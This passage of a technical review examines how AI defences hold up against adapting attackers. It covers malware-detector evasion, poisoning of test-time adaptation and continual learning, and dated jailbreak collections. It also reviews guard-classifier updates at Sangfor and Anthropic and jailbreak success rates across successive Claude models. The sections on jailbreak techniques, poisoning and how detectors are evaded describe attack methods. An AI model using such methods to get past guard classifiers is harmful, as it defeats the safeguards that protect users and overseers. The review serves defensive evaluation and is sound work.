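| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Both attacks draw on the same fragments, so the columns differ only in the search procedure. Against a random forest detector trained against APG, APG had a success rate of 7.8% and REPLICANT 77.4%. A developer who tested the detector only with APG would have badly overestimated its robustness. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to APG repeatedly using a small group of fragments, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns.

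They then hardened the detectors with only half of the fragments. The attacker started with the same half and received another tenth of the full set at each step until it had all the fragments. These are the success rates for REPLICANT.

| Attack used in training | Attacker has the same half | Attacker has all fragments |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

The better training method stayed ahead at every step, but its lead shrank from 41 points to 5. Under APG's attacks, the two methods started at 14.6% and 26.6% and ended about equally robust.

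In CAR's terms, extra fragments enlarge the attack space, so they count as a new attack. The researchers didn't update the detectors after adding the fragments, so the experiment measures error when an attack arrives, not recovery. A defender would have to set δ_unknown at 0.91 or more. Recovery looks possible once the defender knows the new fragments, because detectors hardened with the full set from the start held the same attacker to 9.9%.

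True robust error on malware would be higher than any of these figures, because the test set contains only malware that every detector caught in its original form. Before hardening, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of unmodified malware from 2022.

### Monthly updates against an attacker that stands still

Malware changes over the years even when nobody is targeting a particular detector, so operators have to keep retraining. McFadden and colleagues simulated three years of monthly updates, each using 400 newly labelled apps that the detector had been unsure about. Their method, robust active learning, also runs a round of REPLICANT on each month's malware and trains on the disguises it finds. The F1 score here measures ordinary performance, on undisguised malware.

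| Detector | F1 over three years | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% |

The fourth row looks like forgetting, because updates that contained no attacks removed some of the hardening. Robust active learning seems to prevent this with almost no loss in F1. But the attacker in this table is fixed. It learned its policy, the rule for choosing fragments, during the detector's original training period and never retrained on an updated detector.

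The attack success rate in the third row is 0.1%, but it was 9.9% when REPLICANT could train against detectors hardened in the same way. The comparison is rough because the two experiments cover different test periods, but an attacker that doesn't adapt appears to miss nearly all of the remaining weakness. The 0.6% for robust active learning may be too low for the same reason.

Another experiment compared recorded attacks with a responsive attacker more directly, using unhardened detectors. REPLICANT learned to fool a substitute detector and then faced a different one, which returned only a verdict of "malicious" or "harmless". Disguises that had worked on the substitute fooled the second detector 43.3% of the time. When the same policy could change and resubmit the app up to 20 times, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, since the responsive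 attacker needed about three queries on average to overtake the recorded disguises.

### Defences that adjust themselves to each input

Researchers had met the same problem in image classifiers several years earlier. Adaptive test-time defences do extra computation on every input, either cleaning up the image before classifying it or adjusting the network's internal values. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10, with attacks designed for each one.

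All nine defences were less robust than their developers had reported. Four were less robust than the fixed model they were built on, and one was exactly as robust. The other four improved on their fixed models, but those fixed models had robust accuracies between 0% and 7.7%, and the best of the four defences reached only 33.7%. The defences also took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an image.

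One of them, closed-loop control, corrects the network's internal activations as an image passes through. Its robust accuracy was 34.5% on attacks computed against the fixed network. When Croce and colleagues ran the same 20-step search against the complete defence, accuracy fell to 9.5%, and a stronger search lowered it to 5.6%.

They also found a subtler mistake. AutoAttack returns the original image when its search fails, so anyone who runs it on one model and tries the results on another is testing the second model largely on unaltered images. A defence called SODEF scored 60.9% this way, apparently a 7-point gain over its fixed model's 53.9%. When the researchers kept the most damaging change found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the fixed model, SODEF scored 52.2%. A company that archives attacks for testing later updates should likewise keep changes that narrowly failed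 against the old model, since they may work against the new one.

These defences adjust to one input at a time and don't learn a lasting repair, but testing them on attacks aimed at another model overestimates their robustness in the same way. Some work on lasting updates also tests this way, including *Continual Adversarial Defense*, whose attacks target the undefended classifier. The 2025 experiment on language models by Wang, Qin and colleagues found a smaller effect. Attack success on the repaired model rose from 4% to 9% after the attacker retrained.

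### Letting the attacker choose the training data

A defence that learns from inputs it receives in use takes its training data from anyone who can submit an input, including the attacker. CAR can leave out poisoning because its updates are based on formulas instead, but adversarial resilience has to account for it.

Dai and colleagues suggest test-time adaptation as a possible starting point for resilience, but warn that it can be poisoned. The technique updates a model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, usually to cope with changes such as fog or a noisier camera. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can use these updates to change the model's answers on other people's images.

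Many image networks rescale each internal feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A fixed network uses means and standard deviations from training, while an adapting one calculates them from the current batch of inputs, so its prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

In an invented batch of 200 images, 190 are harmless, and their feature values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker submits the other ten, each with a value of 10. This raises the batch mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. Rescaling would leave a harmless image's value of 0.4 unchanged in a harmless batch, but here it turns 0.4 into about −0.04, changing the sign even though nobody altered the image.

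Wu and colleagues tested this attack on six adaptation methods, using photographs degraded by noise, weather and similar effects. The attacker's goal was to make the model give one chosen image a particular wrong label.

| Dataset | Malicious share of the batch | Success, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83–93% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 93–99% |

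A second version of the attack tried to worsen predictions on all the harmless images. On ImageNet-C, with 10% of the batch malicious, it raised error on the harmless images from 43–48% to 70–79% across the three methods shown. In CAR's terms, this attack violates the bound on clean error, δ_c, as well as any bound on robust error.

The researchers defended against the attack by starting from an adversarially trained network and giving the training-time values 60% of the weight in the rescaling. When 20 of the 200 images in the batch were malicious, these two countermeasures cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C from 100% to about 20%, but more malicious images could raise it again.

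*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) also found four adaptation methods generally vulnerable. However, the attacker in Wu and colleagues' experiments knows the model's weights and can read the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that attackers are unlikely to know the current weights of a model that keeps changing, and proposes tests in which they know less. The success rates above are therefore best read as what an attacker with inside access could achieve.

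### Spoiling a later update

Poisoned data could also make a model worse at learning its next task. Kluss and Bunzel tested this in *Catastrophic Learning* (August 2026), a study of ordinary continual learning, where a model learns ten image classes one after another. They ran 4,480 simulations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three algorithms. Two, iCaRL and ER-ACE, replay stored images from earlier classes. The third, DER, adds a new set of feature-extracting layers for every class and freezes the old ones.

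The attacker controls the training data for one class and tries to stop the model from learning a target class, either that one or a later one. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where later targets were always the next class.

| What the attacker does | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|
| Gives one class's images the next class's label | Fell by up to 40 points with DER, and fell for nearly every class with the other two |
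| Replaces one class's images with the next class's, keeping the labels | Little change or a rise with DER, some falls with the other two |
| Slightly alters the target class's own images | Fell to near zero in almost every case |
| Slightly alters the images of the class before | Mixed, including one rise of over 20 points |

On MNIST, which the researchers tested only with iCaRL, the first two methods lowered accuracy by up to 62 and 60 points, respectively. Replacing images did the most damage when the attacker corrupted the first class and the target was the last. On CIFAR-10, replacing images also increased forgetting of the corrupted class by up to about 25 points.

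The evidence is weakest for the most worrying possibility, that a barely visible change now stops the model from learning something later. The methods that reliably harmed a later class replaced every label or every image in a stage, while the slight alterations worked reliably only on the class whose images they changed. Even those alterations may not have been slight, because the attacker had an ℓ2 budget of 6, which is 12 times the budget in the CAR experiments on CIFAR-10 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

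None of these models had adversarial training, and the researchers tested no countermeasures. If the results also held for a defence that learns one attack type after another, an attacker could corrupt one update so that the next takes longer than Δt. Methods that prevent forgetting might help the attacker, because they resist large changes to anything the model has learned, useful or not. Nobody seems to have tried this attack on an adversarial defence.

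### Possible safeguards

**Labelling by people.** A person who checked every captured image would catch swapped labels and swapped pictures, but would probably miss the slight alterations, because those images keep their correct labels. The monthly malware updates show that correct labels are valuable, but they don't test whether an attacker could corrupt the labelling. Those labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners, and no attacker interfered with them.

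A developer can test each update on trusted data and reject it if the error is too high. This would catch crude poisoning. In one of the experiments by Kluss and Bunzel, slight alterations lowered accuracy on the altered class by up to 70 points, which a test on clean images would reveal. A targeted attack is harder to catch. Wu and colleagues designed one that succeeded more than 75% of the time while lowering accuracy on the other images by only about 2 points. If the invented company's clean error rose from 0.07 to 0.09, it would still be within its δ_c of 0.10. Test-time adaptation also leaves no time for a check, since the model updates and answers on the same batch. None of these studies included a check before the poisoned update reached users.

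Learning from formulas keeps the attacker out of the training data, but an attacker can still adapt an attack to the finished model. Hardening malware detectors worked in much the same way, by generating disguises from a known list of fragments. It greatly reduced the success of attacks that used fragments on the list, but had very little effect once the attacker had the other fragments.

McFadden and colleagues tested the use of held-back test data by keeping half of the fragments out of training. A test limited to the training fragments would have given an attack success rate of 8.7% and missed the rise to 91.3%. To guard against poisoning, the test data would also have to come from a source that the attacker can't write to, which their experiment didn't examine.

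### Measuring δ_known after an update

CAR's definition already requires an attacker who responds to the update. Dai and colleagues write the ideal attack as P(x, y, M), the worst allowed change to image x with label y for model M. When the defender replaces M, the worst change may differ, so a tester has to search for it again. In the CAR game, the attacker can also use knowledge of the defence algorithm to choose search procedures.

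Let h_old be the model before an update and h_new the model after it. Stored attacks that someone computed against h_old are still allowed changes, so for any set of known attacks K

error of h_new on stored attacks ≤ L(h_new, K)

The repair has failed if the error on stored attacks is above δ_known. It may still have failed if the error is below δ_known, so the tester then needs to attack h_new directly. The malware results suggest using more than one search procedure, including at least one not used in training.

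Attackers often don't know a model's weights, but REPLICANT got 78.8% of malicious apps past unhardened detectors using only their verdicts and at most 20 queries per app. Secrecy also tends not to last, and δ_known is supposed to hold for as long as the model is in use. A company that relies on secrecy could report a second, lower error for attackers with limited access, but it should state how many queries it allowed them.

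The new search and the training must both finish within Δt, because nobody knows whether the strict bound has been met until the search is done. Under adversarial resilience, the defender has only captured examples, not an attack program to rerun. To test a repair properly, the defender would have to build a program that generates new attacks of the same kind, much as Peng and colleagues did for jailbreaks, and use it to search for attacks against the updated model.

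## Dated attack records and reports from deployed systems

In nearly every experiment so far, the researchers chose which attack came next and how much it differed from the one before, which a company running a model can't do. The evidence closest to a company's situation comes from dated collections of attacks that people shared and from companies' accounts of their own repairs. Because those companies decide what to publish, their reports should be considered separately from tests by outsiders.

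### Ten months of shared jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, the collection of real user queries that Peng and colleagues also used.

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers estimated which jailbreaks people were using each day from changes in the vote counts across 188 copies of the site's data that the Internet Archive saved during the period. They drew ten jailbreaks a day. On average, they drew half in proportion to votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is popular, and half in proportion to how fast votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest tricks. Another 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub,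 a collection of posts from Reddit, Discord and similar places. The researchers relabelled these because many of the original labels were wrong. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

The result records what people shared, which gives only an estimate of what they typed. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are copies of 76 texts with different requests inserted, roughly 40 copies of each, so a detector that has learned one copy should easily detect another copy of the same text.

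Even so, the dated records roughly preserve the pace of change in 2023. When a researcher tests FGSM, then PGD, then CW, no weeks pass between the attacks, so a company can't use the result to judge whether weekly repairs are frequent enough. In the dated records, old jailbreaks also keep appearing alongside new ones, roughly in proportion to their popularity, so a detector that forgets an old attack loses more accuracy if more people still use it. Harmless prompts change over the same months, which could increase wrongful refusals even if attackers did nothing new.

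A record like this measures average error over the attacks people used, not robust error. Piet and colleagues also limit the collection to reusable, manually written jailbreaks that fit in one message, and they assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

### A detector that labels its own training data

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to detect jailbreaks, using human-labelled prompts from the first month. When they left this detector unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

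They then retrained it every week on everything collected so far. In one version, the training data had correct labels for every new prompt, as if people had checked them all. In the other, called self-training, the previous week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole test period when the detector wrongly blocks 1% or 0.1% of harmless prompts.

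| Updates after the first month | Missed, 1% wrongly blocked | Missed, 0.1% wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-training did as well as perfect labelling, even though it used only the detector's own labels after the first month. On the last month of data, retraining monthly on those labels worked as well as retraining weekly. The 0.1% column depends on very few mistakes, since 0.1% of all the harmless prompts is about 20. However, ten repeated runs gave nearly the same results for both kinds of retraining.

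Piet and colleagues attribute the success of the updates to the slow drift of these jailbreaks. A jailbreak that becomes popular in May still resembles the ones from April, so the April detector labels it correctly, perhaps with a little less confidence. Training on the newly labelled jailbreak restores that confidence and prepares the detector for June's jailbreaks. Without the updates, the small losses of confidence add up until the detector starts missing attacks.

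Self-training depends on having enough human labels at the start. With only one week of them, it could no longer get wrongful blocks down to 0.1%, so the researchers compared the detectors at rates of 1% and 0.3%.

| Updates after the first week | Missed, 1% wrongly blocked | Missed, 0.3% wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Weekly, own labels | 2.5% | 2.7% |
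| Monthly, own labels | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Every two months, own labels | 3.7% | 4.5% |

At the 1% setting, every self-trained detector did worse than the one that was never updated. Presumably the first detector made too many labelling mistakes and the later ones learned them. Self-training also did worse than never updating in two setups that reduced the amount of training. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector found most uncertain raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly above the 2.0% for never updating. A detector that trained only its final layer and kept most of the network fixed missed 3.6% without updates and 4.4% with self-training. Correct labels cut that to 0.1%, so the problem was the labels rather than the reduced training.

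### Jailbreaks unlike the earlier ones

To test a sudden change, the researchers used GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. Neither program produced any of the 2023 jailbreaks in the collection. Of the prompts that got a harmful answer, the continuously updated detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

Self-training would then make the detector worse, at least at first, because it would label 86% of these prompts harmless and add them to its training data. An attacker could also exploit this, much as in the poisoning experiments described earlier, but Piet and colleagues don't test that.

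Their second method, active monitoring, judges a prompt by its effect on a language model. It has three steps:

1. Check whether the model's answer was harmful, and ignore the prompt if it wasn't.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful request from the text around it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, into the same surrounding text. If the answers include at least five kinds of harm, report a jailbreak.

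The third step distinguishes a reusable jailbreak from a single request that happened to get through. Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. On the 2023 jailbreaks, it caught 95.9% of those that produced harmful answers while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts, so it was less accurate than the updated detector on familiar attacks. It also acts only after the model has answered. The researchers suggest using it to flag new attacks for human analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data. This would help defenders notice new attacks, which CAR assumes they have already done.

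### A commercial guardrail updated six times

Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, sells a guard classifier that it updates in roughly this way, with people confirming each new threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six updates between April and June 2026. Several of the researchers work at Sangfor, so the company is reporting on its own product.

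Two things can trigger an update. The first is a new jailbreak technique, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. Sangfor's security team learns of these from customers, its own testing, research papers and online forums. The second is an ordinarily worded request on a harmful subject that the guard wasn't trained on. Customers report most of these. A bank, for example, might notice that the guard allows requests for help with gambling.

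The system also searches its traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar conversations in the training data, and averages how different they are:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [ 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) ], summed over those ten conversations x′

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means nothing in the training data is close. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data, groups similar ones together, and sends a group to the security team once it reaches 30 conversations. Grouping matters because about one conversation in 100 would pass the first filter even if live traffic looked just like the training data. But it takes time for a group to reach 30. If three people a day ask about a new subject, the team won't see it for ten days.

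Once the team has confirmed a threat, three agents, each a program built around language models, carry out the update.

For a new technique, the first agent infers rewriting rules from about 30 examples and applies them to harmful and harmless requests on many subjects. For a new subject, it imitates the examples and also writes harmless look-alikes, such as advice on avoiding gambling. Each update starts with about 4,000 generated conversations.

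**Validation.** The second agent checks the labels and coverage, then has the current guard classify every conversation eight times. It keeps every conversation that the guard misclassifies at least once or classifies with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones. In the two updates the researchers examined most closely, dropping all the easy conversations lowered the final score by 8 to 9 points.

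The third agent retrains the guard from its base model on the data kept from every update so far, then decides what to do with the retrained guard based on its F1 score.

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, generation starts again. After a second failure, people take over.
- If F1 is at least 95 and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier threat, the new guard is ready for release.
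- Otherwise, the agent adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, then tests the guard again.

The release rule is similar to the stricter clause proposed earlier because it protects old defences separately while the guard learns a new one. However, it compares each version only with the previous one, so a defence could lose 5 points in every update and still pass. The defence against the first threat could therefore lose up to 25 points over the next five updates.

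### Scores on new and old threats

Nothing like that happened. The table gives F1 scores for the six threats, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat | Before its update | After its update | After the sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| False claims that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
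| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guard's score fell by at most 0.6 points on any earlier threat. Training on all the retained data every time is full replay, which is practical here because the guard has only 1.7 billion parameters. On six general safety benchmarks, the final guard scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than the original.

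The researchers also built test sets from published attacks that Sangfor hadn't trained on. On one that uses classical Chinese, successive versions of the guard scored between 91.7 and 97.3 with no clear trend, so differences of a few points between versions may mean little. The researchers tested every version on the same stored prompts, and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the updated guard. For two threats, Ming and colleagues break the F1 score into precision and recall.

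| Threat | Guard | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 57.4% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling | Updated | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | Original | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| Role-play | Updated | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The original guard already caught nearly all the harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless ones, and the update fixed that. This is the best evidence so far that a repair can teach a guard to tell an attack from harmless prompts that resemble it, as in the screenplay example. It also means that a count of threats "closed" combines attacks that got through with harmless requests that were wrongly blocked. The paper's main results don't include the share of ordinary customer traffic that the guard blocks by mistake.

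Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar prompts. It flagged none of the prompts involving false claims about territory or physical harm, because their wording was not unusual. On the other four threats it flagged between 20% and 60% of the prompts, far fewer than in Yang and colleagues' own test on well-known jailbreaks.

### What the 16 hours include

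An update took about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra reinforcement learning. Of the 16 hours, people spent two confirming the threat and preparing examples, while generation took five, validation three and training six. The security team's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat. Over about two months, Sangfor faced 15 threats that required an update, and the system handled 14. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and people took over. Scores are available for only the six threats that the researchers selected as representative.

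The measured time starts when the security team begins work on the threat, so it excludes the time when the threat went unnoticed or examples were accumulating. It also seems to end before release, since the researchers write that new versions must still pass a release review. A company using this system could probably meet a seven-day recovery window under CAR, which starts the window at discovery. We can't tell from the figures whether it would meet adversarial resilience, which counts from the attacker's first access to the attack.

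Sangfor keeps the human confirmation step partly to protect against poisoning, because an attacker would have to get false examples past the security team. This is a reasonable precaution, but the paper doesn't report any attempt to defeat it.

### Anthropic's rapid response in 2025

The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, describes a similar process for more dangerous requests, those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most questions in a field, because it expects that building such a weapon would take dozens of questions over weeks or months.

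Anthropic uses guard classifiers to check prompts and answers as they pass, and it has three ways of learning that a jailbreak has got through. Slower, more accurate classifiers reread conversations afterwards, outside researchers can earn up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch public forums and black markets. When the company finds a jailbreak, it judges the severity, uses a language model to write many variants, as Peng and colleagues proposed, and retrains the guard classifiers on them. It says it can often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but responding to an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion document from Anthropic, gives the aim as "within days to weeks".

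The company tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. It divided them by date, trained on variants of the first half and tested on the second. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date gives a better test than splitting at random, since a defender can only learn from past attacks. But nobody had aimed these stored attacks at the new classifier, so 0.53% is a lower limit on the error.

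Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although Anthropic adds that deploying it could take days. Building and evaluation together took at most 2 hours and 40 minutes, or about 1% of a ten-day response. These figures, which come from a developer, support the argument in earlier sections that training would take up little of the recovery window.

The retrained classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9% before retraining. Anthropic expects that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would reduce this, but reports no result. Because these questions closely resemble harmful ones, the increase is much better evidence of the effect on biologists than on ordinary users.

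The company tested the new guard against stored jailbreaks from an earlier round of paid testing, using only those that had drawn out at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The previous system blocked 93.1% of them and the new one blocked 98.3%. This is the check on stored attacks recommended earlier, and it shows improvement rather than forgetting, though it compares only two versions.

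Anthropic also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That share depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. At a limit of one day in ten, jailbreaks that lasted ten days each could appear only once every 100 days, while jailbreaks fixed within a day could appear every ten days. The forecast could therefore mean rare jailbreaks with slow repairs or frequent jailbreaks with fast repairs, and Anthropic doesn't say in the report which it had in mind. The forecast also excludes jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, which Anthropic treats separately and considers unlikely to help.

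Anthropic redacted the published report, removing proprietary information, details that could help attackers and some preliminary analyses, and kept its full account of the threats internal. The company says that testing found "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it has fixes for all of them, but it doesn't give the number, when each was found or how long each took to fix. The figure of 1 to 10 days describes what the company says it can do, and no dated case supports it.

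### The Fable 5 suspension

A dated case from a year later involves a different kind of risk. Claude Fable 5 is a general-purpose model with guard classifiers meant to stop people from using it for serious cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions and is available to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
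|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US government, having learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A narrower method led to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues that this was routine defensive work, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested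 could write the same code.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company. The post gives no figure for close variants, where the repairs tested by Peng and colleagues were weakest. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, but doesn't say how much more often. The Decoder notes that users had already complained of excessive restrictions before the change. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless request is blocked gets a weaker answer instead of none.

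Recovery time can't be calculated from these dates, because Anthropic doesn't say when Amazon's researchers found the method, when it heard about it or when it finished the classifier. The 18 days from 12 to 30 June are how long the controls lasted. Anthropic had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test the new safeguards. The only source for the result is Anthropic's report that the center's researchers found both the old and new versions "extraordinarily strong".

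The suspension is also a response that CAR's definitions don't account for. A switched-off model resembles the system that refuses everything, which meets the 2025 definition but fails the 2024 game. If unavailability counts as a wrongful refusal, Anthropic violated any reasonable δ_c for more than two weeks.

### Deciding which jailbreaks to repair first

Anthropic's 2025 process already ranked jailbreaks by severity. After the suspension, the company proposed a formal scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In a follow-up post, Anthropic describes a draft with five levels, from 0 to 4. The level depends on four scores:

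- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

If the first score is zero, the level is zero regardless of the others. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

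In CAR, by contrast, a known attack stays in the knowledge set forever and counts as much as any other. On Anthropic's scale, an attack can lose priority because other tools have caught up, even if the defence against it has not improved. That is sensible for a company with limited staff, but a developer following the scale could let an old defence lapse and have good reason not to repair it. Anyone who sees error rise on old attacks would therefore need to check how much harm those attacks can still do.

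Anthropic has also opened a public channel for reporting possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is creating a team to monitor key reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives no deadline for finishing a repair, so it has no equivalent of Δt.

### An outside test of three successive models

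None of these reports shows whether a developer's old defences still work in its next model. Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, provides some evidence from outside the company in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Franco attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests.

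Two published attacks ran in full against all three models. In the tree search, an attacking language model tries several wordings, keeps the most promising and refines them using the target's replies. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, with an appeal to authority or a hypothetical setting, and gets no feedback. Five language models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and an attack counted only if at least four of them rated the answer harmful. Each of the three target models received 15,652 attempts.

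| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Attack success halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then tripled. Fable 5 returned an empty response to almost half of the attempts, which Franco says explains much of its lead under tree search. When only answered attempts are counted, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost equally vulnerable to tree search. The persuasion results persist after the same adjustment, so Franco considers them the real loss of robustness.

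The first three rows apply to CAR's robust error, which includes attacks that draw no answer because those attacks have failed. If a guard classifier produced some of the empty responses, leaving them out would remove part of the defence from the test. The adjusted rows can help in guessing at the cause. A model that declines to answer more often may be more cautious and might also refuse more harmless requests, but the study didn't test any harmless requests, so its results can't show whether this happens.

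The counts also bound the union error, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. Against Fable 5.1, tree search succeeded on 685 of the 7,826 requests and persuasion on 597, so the union error is between 8.8% (685 requests) and 16.4% (1,282 requests). For Fable 5, it is between 5.0% and 5.4%. The newer model's union error is higher regardless of how much the successes overlap.

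The largest doubt about the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and with a newer attacking model, so both the target and the attacker changed. He gives three reasons for thinking that the newer attacker can't explain the whole difference. One is that a stronger attacker should help the persuasion and tree search attacks about equally, whereas the gap between the Fable models under tree search is "exactly zero" among answered attempts. However, his own table shows a gap, with rates of 9.74% and 12.07%. A stronger attacker might also help the persuasion attack more, because that attack gets only one try and its success may depend more on how well the attacking model writes. A better reason is that success on requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5% under tree search, which a stronger attacker alone would not cause. Running the newer attacker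 against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco says that nobody has done so.

The choice of judges matters less. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 whether one judge or all five had to agree, although the comparison with Opus 4.8 reverses under the most lenient rules. Franco has not had people check the verdicts on a large scale, and the tests don't reproduce all the safeguards around a deployed product.

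If the rise is real, the model lost robustness to a known attack between versions, which a bound on known attacks is meant to limit. This isn't necessarily forgetting in this report's sense, since no public evidence shows that training on newer attacks caused it. The developer might have deliberately made the model less cautious after complaints about refusals. Simple disguises, such as encoding a request in Base64, rarely worked, succeeding in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco didn't test them on Fable 5.1.

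### The missing date

The table separates developers' accounts from outside work and lists what each makes public about the four quantities that matter most for CAR.

| Source | Who measured | Discovery delay | Recovery time | Error on old attacks | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Outside researchers, no deployed system | No | Retraining interval only | Only within an overall rate | Held at 0.1% to 1% |
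| Ming and colleagues | The developer | No | 16 to 24 hours, apparently before release review | Yes, as F1 | For two threats |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The developer | No | 1 to 10 days, no dated case | 1.7% on stored attacks | For one set of biology questions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The developer | No | Length of the suspension only | No | An increase, no rate |
| Franco | Outside researcher | No | No | Yes, for two attacks | No |

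Discovery delay is missing from all of these sources, even the dated record. Piet and colleagues treat a jailbreak as new on the day its votes peaked and discard the earlier data, which removes the weeks in which it was spreading. Someone could recover part of that time from the saved copies of the website by comparing the date of the first copy that lists each jailbreak with the date its votes peaked.

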